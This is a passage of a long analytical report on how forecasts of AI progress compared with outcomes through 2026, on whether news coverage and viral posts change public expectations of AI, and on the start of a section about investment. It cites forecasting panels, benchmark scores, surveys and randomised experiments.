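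The assets also differ in how long they last. A railway embankment lasts more than a century and fibre lasts decades, but the processors in an AI data centre become outdated within several years. If AI revenue fell as far behind schedule as railway revenue did, later users would inherit buildings and power connections but would have to buy new processors. Software and research findings would survive, and they are easy to copy. Perez's comparison with railways is therefore stronger for the boom's software and research than for most of its physical assets. Janeway's other test is how investors pay, and he points to deals in which chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers finance one another.

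Talk of an "AI bubble" is a story too, and Economic Historian's *The Narrative Life of a Bubble* examines whether it changes what investors do. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, warned of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996. Markets fell briefly and then climbed for three more years. For most of that time, investors who had ignored him were richer for it, as investors who ignored the railway sceptics had been in the 1830s. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000, lost 77% by September 2002, and did not regain its peak value after inflation until 2018.

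## Are expectations ahead of measured progress or behind it?

Critics who call AI oversold and observers who think people underrate it can both point to failed forecasts. The critics can cite Hinton's remark about radiologists. The observers can cite a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave about 2054 as their median date for AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven such problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. By November 2026, AI had helped to solve two of them within three months.

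Anyone can build such a list by choosing examples that fit. A fairer test uses written forecasts that specify a date and a measurement, and counts both those that came true and those that didn't.

### Forecasts with a date and a number

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament score its first results. The 169 participants, a mix of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in scored tournaments), answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI.

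Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations answer new questions each month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). For most questions, each person gives a middle estimate and a range they think has an even chance of containing the true answer.

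Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and his October 2026 scorecard compares his own and other people's forecasts with the outcomes. The table lists some of those forecasts alongside well-known predictions from outside the panel. Group figures are medians. FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming.

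| Claim | Who made it | Forecast | Outcome | Date of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | LEAP experts, mid-2025 | 31% by end of 2025 | 41% | End of 2025 |
| Best FrontierMath score | Todd, August 2025 | 32%, probably for end of 2025 | 41% | End of 2025 |
| Best FrontierMath score | LEAP experts, mid-2025 | 75% by end of 2030 | 94% | September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, hard problems | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 14% in 2026 | At least 33% | Around end of 2025 |
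| Longest task at 80% success | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours | 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize rank | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Navier–Stokes, Riemann | September and November 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion | July 2026 |
| Share of US work that AI assists | Most LEAP forecasters, 2025 | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% | End of 2025 |
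| Machines outperform radiologists | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | By 2021 | Missed | 2021 |
| A million Tesla robotaxis | Elon Musk, 2019 | 2020 | Missed | 2020 |
| Speech recognition goes mainstream | Bill Gates, from 1997 | Various dates, 2002 to 2015 | Decades late | 2020s |
| AI smarter than any human | Elon Musk | End of 2025 | Missed | End of 2025 |

### Tests of mathematics and programming

When LEAP's experts made their FrontierMath forecasts, the best model had solved 19% of the problems. The best score at the end of 2025 was well above their median forecast but just inside the range they gave a 50% chance of containing it. The typical expert had given only a one-in-four chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, but the best model reached 94% in September 2026. The public had expected a score of 50% by 2030.

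Todd's scorecard probably misdates one of his forecasts. He writes that he forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which would make the 94% result nearly three times his estimate. But the questionnaire, which Murphy and colleagues print in full, asked about the first days of 2026, 2028 and 2031. His 32% is almost the same as the other experts' figure for the end of 2025, and if he gave it for that date, he was about nine points too low. His 97% forecast for 2030 was wrong by more than three years.

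The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives experts' median forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A commenter on the post points out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so each was worth almost seven points. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. On either figure, a model reached the experts' 2030 estimate around the time the survey closed.

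The time horizon forecasts became outdated nearly as quickly. In spring 2026 the organisers asked how long a task AI would be able to do by the end of the year with 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's 50% horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the starting point at 1.5 hours on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Todd's forecast for the end of the year was six hours.

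The same people estimated when the horizon would reach eight hours. The public's median was 2037, the experts' 2030 and the superforecasters' 2028. Getting from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings, so the public's date implies one doubling every four to five years and the experts' date one every 18 to 24 months. The horizon doubled within three weeks of the survey's opening. One strong model can produce such a jump after a quiet spell, so it would be wrong to expect another doubling three weeks later. But the public's date requires progress to nearly stop.

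Some people's forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were roughly right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers an online survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecast for the math benchmark FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also close on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. But they were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software.

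### The problems nobody had solved

Forecasts about unsolved problems in mathematics were even further off. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

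Williams's headline credited the mathematician with the proof, while Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited only AI. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This division of labour affects how the forecasts are scored, because the researchers surveyed in 2024 were estimating when AI would solve such a problem, and a strict judge might not count a joint proof. LEAP's version of the question also counts substantial assistance, so the Riemann proof meets it easily. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

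According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2024 survey was the fourth in a series that began in 2016. The researchers' median date for the event was 2054, about 30 years away, but it happened in less than two. An earlier date was always possible under that forecast, since half of the probability lay before 2054. LEAP's experts came closer in 2025, with a median 60% chance by 2040, although a quarter of them put the chance below 30%. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advance, and Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

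### Revenue and use at work

The forecasters who predicted benchmark results accurately greatly underestimated revenue. Epoch AI's 421 respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the question, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents' reasoning implied that revenue would triple, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

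Revenue also grew faster than projected in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. They expected the leading company's revenue to reach $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

Forecasters also seem to have underestimated the use of AI at work, but this case is less clear. LEAP asked about the share of working hours in which Americans use generative AI, though Todd describes it as a share of tasks. The organisers told respondents that the share was 2% in autumn 2024, so a forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 meant a doubling. Economists later revised their estimate for that autumn to about 4.1%, the middle of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. If the 5.7% that Todd reports comes from the same series, the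 real increase was about 40%, and forecasters underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth.

### Dates that came and went

Before the recent run of underestimates, people who worked on AI had long promised too much too soon. In the 1990s many speech researchers, including Roberto Pieraccini, thought natural conversation with machines was a few years away, and they kept saying so for decades. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls a list that a blogger compiled in 2005 of the dates Bill Gates had given for speech recognition to become mainstream: 2007, 2002, 2008, 2003, 2010 and 2015. Pieraccini says meeting the expectations of that period took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

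Self-driving cars followed a similar course, arriving years after most of the promised dates. Ford said in 2016 that it would have driverless cars in a ride service in 2021, and Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis for 2020. Murphy and colleagues estimate that driverless cars supplied 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. As of May 2025, Waymo was the only company providing driverless trips. One LEAP panellist said that driverless cars had always looked nearer than they proved to be.

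Hinton has since admitted that he was wrong about radiologists, as Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*. Bolt, who writes for the conservative site Townhall, presents the admission as evidence that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs, but one occupation is weak evidence for such a general claim. Hinton had also treated two separate claims as one, that machines would soon read scans better than people and that hospitals would therefore need no new radiologists. The second would not have followed even if the first had come true on time, because radiologists do more than read scans.

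In materials science, the word "discovery" overstated what AI had achieved. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising, and compared this to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Some were close variants of known materials, and others contained rare radioactive elements. DeepMind had made an advance in predicting which structures would be stable, but a predicted structure is only a candidate until someone makes it and finds a use for it.

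The heads of AI companies have also tended to give dates that were too early. Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger, which logs what it considers the loudest public predictions, reaches a harsher verdict in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By August 2026, only one of the five predictions it had settled had come true. The misses included Hinton's and Musk's forecasts, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

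The ledger and Todd differ mostly in how they score predictions that come true late. A prediction that comes true ten months late is a miss in the ledger, but Todd treats it as nearly a success. Someone deciding whether to train for a job can tolerate a ten-month error, but an investor who has borrowed money may not be able to.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, avoid this problem by estimating how fast AI was moving through the events of *AI 2027*, the scenario they had helped to write. They put it at about 65% of the predicted pace in February 2026 and about 75% by July. At 75%, a development that the scenario places 12 months ahead takes 16 months. They were grading their own work, and other ways of averaging the same predictions give 75% to 84% for February. But the scenario, which many readers dismissed as science fiction, was a few months too fast,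 while the median expert forecast in LEAP on FrontierMath was more than four years too slow.

### Paid work and the economy

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer than most benchmarks to measuring useful work. They collected projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis, and gave the same briefs to AI agents. Human judges decided whether each result was at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

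In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the projects, while its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%. Someone who concluded from the 2.5% figure that agents could not do paid work was right in October 2025 but badly out of date a year later. The best agent still fails on more than half of the projects, and a client who has to check every result to find the failures saves less time than one would expect from the 41.3% success rate.

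None of this has yet had a large effect on GDP, the total output of the economy. Todd and most forecasters expected this. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but GDP growth of only 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual official and private forecasts. Even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, experts expected growth of around 4% a year.

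The survey by Karger and colleagues is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's survey of expectations, in which the staff's answers implied growth of 17.1% in 2030. The difference comes partly from the method, since Karger and colleagues asked directly about growth, while Anthropic's figure came from an economic model. People asked directly can allow for slow adoption, regulation and electricity shortages, which a calculation from time savings may leave out.

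Karger and colleagues also found that economists disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive, so better benchmark results would resolve only a small part of their disagreement. Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years is a forecast of economic impact, and its deadline is more than three years away.

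### Who was wrong about what

Since 2022, most people have underestimated AI's capability on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. People often overestimated how well machines would handle the physical world or ordinary human speech. Forecasts of adoption have been far too low for AI revenue and far too high for driverless cars. Forecasters who expected no large economic change by 2026 have been right, and predictions of rapid upheaval have either failed or not yet reached their deadlines.

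Unlike the recent underestimates, one forecast of public concern was too high. Epoch AI's respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much other people think about it.

The public usually expects the least of AI, followed by superforecasters, experts, and company leaders, who expect the most. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that later happened, while experts had given 24.6%. The most surprising of the four was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had rated at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. It is also the only prediction that the AI Forecast Ledger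 counts as a success.

The experts' more accurate AI forecasts do not show that they had better judgement, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all the settled questions. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two crude rules, which assumed either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The first rule works well for rare disasters but would have been very inaccurate for AI benchmarks.

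Superforecasters seem to have raised their expectations the most. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public.

### Are the scorecards fair?

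A sceptic can object that companies train their models to do well on benchmarks. This is harder with FrontierMath because its problems are unpublished, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) also lists corrections on 12 June 2026 to 123 of the roughly 300 problems that LEAP's question covers.

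Those corrections could explain a good part of the jump from 41% to 94%. If half of them changed which answer counted as right, a perfect solver would have scored only about 80% on the old version, and a model that now scores 94% would have scored about 75%. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2030 was also 75%, so it would still have been more than four years too slow, but the error would have been smaller. Under LEAP's rules, the organisers will try to have models tested on the original problems if the benchmark changes.

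Training for the test cannot explain the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and other open problems, since nobody had the answers to train on. But mathematics may be a special case. One LEAP panellist noted that it suits AI because answers are typically easy to verify, which gives developers a clear signal for training models. Progress could be much slower on work where nobody can quickly tell a good result from a bad one, and the Remote Labor Index covers only projects that a judge can compare with a finished example.

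Each scorecard also partly reflects how its questions were chosen. LEAP's organisers prefer questions that can be settled with data, which favours benchmarks, and the ledger's compilers pick attention-grabbing predictions, which favours exaggeration. The benchmark misses are also not fully independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five tests tend to rise together, possibly because they draw on the same underlying ability. One unexpectedly good year for AI therefore produces forecasting errors on all of them at once, and six rows on mathematics and programming may amount to only one or two separate pieces of evidence.

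Eighteen months is a short period, and this one happened to include an acceleration. Todd says his early forecasts were too low because in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable, and his forecasts would have looked better if progress had slowed. The 2022 tournament covers a longer period, and its participants also underestimated AI. But only four of its AI questions were resolved, and if each result had been equally likely to land above or below the forecasts, all four would have landed above about one time in 16.

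### What would settle the matter

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the usual weaknesses of expert surveys: answers depend on the wording of the question, on who responds and on any number shown first. LEAP's 2% figure for AI at work is one such number. The review also notes that asking the same people repeatedly helps separate real changes of mind from noise and shows who adjusts best to new evidence.

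The questions also need to be about things that someone will eventually measure. In a 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences what share of all paid human tasks machines could feasibly do. The median answer was 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The 40% forecast for 2023 looks like a large overestimate, but nobody has measured the share, so a defender could say that the tasks were feasible and employers had not yet automated them.

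A better record would include equal numbers of predictions about capability, adoption and impact, on topics that do not all depend on the same new model. It would keep each benchmark unchanged, check the starting figures, and cover predictions by newspapers and executives as well as panels. Unbiased forecasters should see about half of the outcomes land above their middle estimates. If 15 or more out of 20 independent outcomes did, chance would be a poor explanation, since that would happen only about 2% of the time. The outcomes should also fall between the lower and upper estimates about half the time, which tests whether forecasters know how uncertain they are.

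Part of that record will be available in early 2028, when LEAP's forecasts for 2027 can be checked. The panel has already underestimated progress on benchmarks. Experts expect 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 to be driverless, the public expects 5%, and superforecasters, whose AI forecasts have been among the least accurate so far, expect 2%.

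## Do news and viral posts change what people expect of AI?

The public has expected slower progress on AI benchmarks than experts or superforecasters have, and slower progress than the models went on to make. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that newspapers and viral posts give people exaggerated expectations. The press may exaggerate less than its critics think, or readers may discount what they read. Researchers have studied the press by coding the content of articles, and they study readers by giving randomly chosen groups different messages and comparing their answers.

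### What newspapers print

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Trained students recorded whether each article focused more on benefits or costs, whether it contained grandiose promises, and whether it described AI as falling short of earlier promises. Benefits dominated in 46% of articles and costs in 37%. Most articles contained neither grandiose promises nor disappointment, but disappointment was the more common of the two. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings, and only five mentioned mass job losses.

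The tone varied greatly with whom the journalist cited. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that cited only people with a stake in the product (such as its developers or sellers), in 46% of those that also cited other people, and in 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake. The subject of the story may explain both the sources and the tone, since a reporter covering a product launch tends to call the maker and a reporter investigating harm tends to call the people harmed. Some journalists also supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, costs dominated in 38% of those in the Times and 7% of those in the Journal.

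The study period ended five months before ChatGPT came out, so the newspapers were describing AI as an everyday technology with clear limits just before it surprised nearly everyone. A newspaper can avoid hype and still leave its readers unprepared. The findings may not hold for later years, because the three newspapers published far more about AI from 2023 on.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares news coverage of AI across regions. Piper and Pearman collected 8,924 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They compared these with 4,000 articles that mentioned AI only in passing or matched the search by accident, for example through the phrase "Air India". Two language models summarised the moral of each story in a sentence and a few keywords, and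 rated its tone. North American coverage of AI produced more keywords such as "risk" and "greed" and fewer such as "progress" and "cooperation", and was 15.1 percentage points more likely than coverage elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral.

Much of this gap seems to come from North American news being more negative in general. The models rated 33% of North American articles about AI as negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But they also rated 41% of the North American comparison articles as negative, compared with 15% to 25% elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points.

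That adjustment may remove too much. The models were asked how the story presented AI, so the tone rating for an article about AI already includes some of the concern that Piper and Pearman wanted to explain. It is also unclear what the models were rating in a comparison article that barely mentioned AI. North American papers are probably negative about most things, but how much more negative they are about AI is less certain than the two figures suggest.

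Both studies count against the claim that the press fuels hype, at least for prestigious newspapers. However, an article can be cautious in tone and still make large claims about what AI can do. A warning that AI will soon replace most office workers is negative, but it implies more capable AI than a cheerful report about a tool that drafts emails. Neither team checked the articles' claims about capability against test results. Both also left out social media, where the RSA rumour grew.

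### What one message does

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about AI when they are told it could replace workers sooner. In March 2024 they divided 2,440 US adults at random into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with a different date for each group: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

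The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. People who read one of the three forecasts were, as a group, more concerned about technological unemployment than those who read nothing, but they wanted the same policies. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the forecasts hardly changed the dates people expected, and that only the 2060 forecast raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the distant date more credible, but they did not test this.

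If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question, the difference between two groups of that size has to be about six percentage points to be statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but it could have missed a small one.

Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) measured smaller changes in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements. They asked people what share of jobs they expected AI to replace, before and after reading a message. The analysis covers 2,399 full-time workers in the United States and 1,726 in Japan, surveyed in May and June 2024. One group read that a well-known study estimated that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and the other read the same sentence with 47%. Before reading the message, the median respondent expected AI to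 replace 10% of jobs within one year, 20% within five and 30% within ten.

Many people did not budge. For the ten-year horizon, 46% of Americans and 59% of Japanese respondents gave the same estimate afterwards. Aoki and colleagues summarised the movement of the whole sample with an equation:

change in estimate = a + b × (figure in the message − first estimate) + c × (first estimate) + personal characteristics

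The number b is the weight people put on the message. For the ten-year estimate it was 0.07 in the United States and 0.11 in Japan, and for the one-year estimate it was 0.02 and 0.03. If two similar Americans both start at 30%, and one reads 47% while the other reads 14%, their ten-year estimates end up about 2.3 points apart (the 33-point gap between the messages × 0.07). The paper's text describes an effect a hundred times larger, but its table of results and the many unchanged answers fit the smaller one. Americans who were unsure of their first estimate put a weight of 0.15 on the message, three times as much as confident ones.

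The message was also blunter than the research behind it, which estimated how much work was "exposed" to automation. Aoki and colleagues changed this to "replaced" because they thought respondents would interpret "exposed" in different ways. Newspaper readers often see research simplified in the same way, but even this simplified message moved the average belief by only a few points.

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy about automation and AI in October and November 2024. Some first read a fictitious politician's statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition on the subject. The table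 shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The 12-point rise in mentions of job losses is the largest effect in any of these experiments, but some respondents may have repeated what they had just read. None of the statements made people think their own jobs were significantly more at risk. The statements mostly influenced people who had previously leaned the other way, so opinions moved closer together.

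When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups in their policy views. With about 750 people in each group, the survey could have missed a remaining effect of up to five points. But they found no sign that reading one statement, even closely enough to pass a test on it, changed people's views for long.

Another experiment may show whether an explanation changes beliefs more than a forecast does. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), a trial registered in June, would show each of 1,500 people one of three educational videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the third covers an unrelated economics theorem. Its registry entry listed no results as of late October.

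### Why repetition could matter more

These experiments measure the effect of one more message on people who have already heard many. By March 2024, everyone in Menon and Zhang's experiment, including the comparison group, had lived through 16 months of news about ChatGPT. The experiment therefore could not show whether that coverage had already changed their expectations.

Small effects can also add up. Suppose that each time someone hears that AI will replace 47% of jobs, they close 7% of the gap between their own estimate and that figure, as the American weight implies. Suppose too that half of any movement fades within a month. If b is the 7% and k is the share of the movement that survives until the next message, repeated exposure eventually closes this share of the original gap:

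b / (1 − k × (1 − b))

| How often the person hears the claim | k | Share of the gap closed in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.50 | 13% |
| Weekly | 0.85 | 34% |
| Daily | 0.98 | 77% |

Someone who started at 20% would eventually settle at about 29% with weekly reminders and 41% with daily ones. An experiment that showed this person the message once would find a two-point change at first and almost none two months later, although the same message repeated daily could move them by 21 points.

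The calculation shows only what could happen. It counts each repetition as new evidence, whereas a careful reader would count 50 articles about the same study only once. Opposing stories can also cancel each other out. In the contagion model, a story runs out of new listeners, so few stories would reach the same person every day for long.

Surveys do show beliefs shifting over longer periods. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety AIMS 2023 and 2021 summary* reports that Americans were significantly more concerned about AI in 2023 than in 2021. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which uses the same series of surveys, people also came to expect advanced AI sooner. Their median forecast for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities, was only two years. Stories about AI could explain these changes, but so could direct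 experience with ChatGPT, which millions of people tried between the two surveys.

The public was already expecting AI soon years earlier. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, published in January 2019, found that Americans saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026, much earlier than experts did. Yet in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's median date for AI that could reliably complete eight-hour software tasks was 2037. People seem to give earlier dates for a vague, dramatic idea than for a specific task.

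Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, found a similar puzzle in a 2024 survey of 1,026 people in Sweden. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to machines that could do every type of job as well as people, but 33.9% thought it would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. Both answers can be right, because a superintelligence would not need to be able to do every job. But some respondents may have recognised the idea of uncontrollable machines from films and news without connecting it to any view of what AI can do. If so, stories can make a scenario familiar without much changing practical expectations, such as whether people will need to retrain.

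### Using AI compared with reading about it

People who use AI heavily tend to expect more from it, as Anthropic's survey of its heavy users found. In the American part of the experiment by Aoki and colleagues, people who used generative AI privately started with higher estimates of job replacement and changed them less after reading the expert figure. This fits the idea that first-hand experience makes people surer of their beliefs, so a news story changes those beliefs less. The link between private use and higher estimates did not appear in Japan, where about 31% of respondents used AI privately, compared with about 69% in the United States.

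Using AI may also turn a general worry about it into a personal one. A bulletin from the Phoenix Center, an American policy institute, estimates that concern about AI's effect on society carries over into concern for oneself at a rate of about 0.51 among heavy users, compared with 0.41 among light users. People who have watched AI do part of their own work may have more reason to think it will hurt their jobs as well as other people's. But heavy users often work in jobs that AI can affect, and a survey cannot fully separate the effect of the job from the effect of using AI.

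King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes a randomised experiment by the political scientist Yotam Margalit and a co-author. In February 2023 they recruited American workers on an online job platform, about 1,500 of whom completed the study. They told some workers that an algorithm had chosen their task and others that a person had. Each worker then rated eight expert comments, which were mostly favourable to AI, mostly unfavourable, or about fashion. Several days later, under the name of a different employer, the researchers asked the workers whether algorithms should make various government decisions.

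Working for an algorithm made people less satisfied with their assignment and led them to put in less effort, but it did not change their views on government use of AI. Reading comments about AI did change some of those views. Support for letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building was 12 points higher among people who had read favourable comments, and eight points lower among people who had read unfavourable ones, than among people who had read about fashion. Favourable comments also moved people who were initially sceptical towards AI. The comments had little effect on views about parole decisions, which most people wanted a human to make.

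This is the best evidence that reading can matter more than experience, but the only experience it covers is receiving an algorithm's decision. That teaches a person little about what AI can do, unlike watching a chatbot write a report in a minute. The workers also read more carefully than most people read the news, because they had to rate each comment and explain which was most persuasive. A fairer comparison would randomly assign people to a month's access to the best available model or a month of news about it, then ask both groups what they expect AI to do next.

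### Separating a story from an event

Outside experiments, the effect of a story is hard to separate from the effect of the event it covers, because the two usually come at the same time. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution in the same month that Anthropic's repeat survey found more Americans expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The rise could reflect the solution, the coverage of it, or a change in who answered the survey.

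Researchers rarely collect the data needed to tell whether news and viral posts change what people expect of AI. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, 12.4% used survey experiments and 3.2% analysed news media. A one-time survey records what people believe but not where those beliefs came from, and an analysis of articles does not show who believed them.

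One improvement is to survey people before and after a particular event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard book talk about AI risk, taken before and after the talk on 11 March 2026. This design records changes in the same setting within hours. But people who attend such a talk have chosen to hear the argument, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell whether they changed their minds or gave the answers they thought the organisers wanted.

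An unexpected viral post offers a better test if a survey is already running. The survey would question a new random sample every day, so people interviewed the day before the post would be similar, on average, to those interviewed the day after. Any sudden difference in their answers would then come from the post or from something else that happened at the same time. To help tell which, researchers could compare days when a false or unsupported claim spread but no new result appeared, days when an important result received little attention, and days when a result and a story arrived together.

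Survey questions should cover capability, adoption and impact separately. They should also include an unrelated subject, such as the price of solar power, because a shift in those answers too would suggest that the sample had changed. Interviewing the same people again after a week and after two months would show whether the effect faded, and whether people who had believed a false claim stopped believing it after a correction.

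Such a survey would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point shift in a question on which people are evenly split, researchers need about 4,400 interviews before the post and as many after it. If only a fifth of people saw the post and it moved their answers by ten points, the average would shift by two points, and detecting that takes about 9,800 interviews before and after. Asking people whether they saw the post does not solve the problem, because those who did probably already followed AI more closely.

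The RSA rumour would have been a good test of whether a story alone changes what people expect of AI, because for about two days the public had a dramatic story and no result to go with it. A survey already running that weekend could have measured its effect.

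## Do AI stories move investment?

Investment is one of the easier places to look for the effects of stories about AI capabilities, because stock exchanges record prices all day, while a survey can catch the effect of a viral post only if it is already running. But price moves are easy to misread, because commentators find a cause for almost every large one, as they did when Anthropic's shares jumped during the encryption rumour.

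### How an event study works

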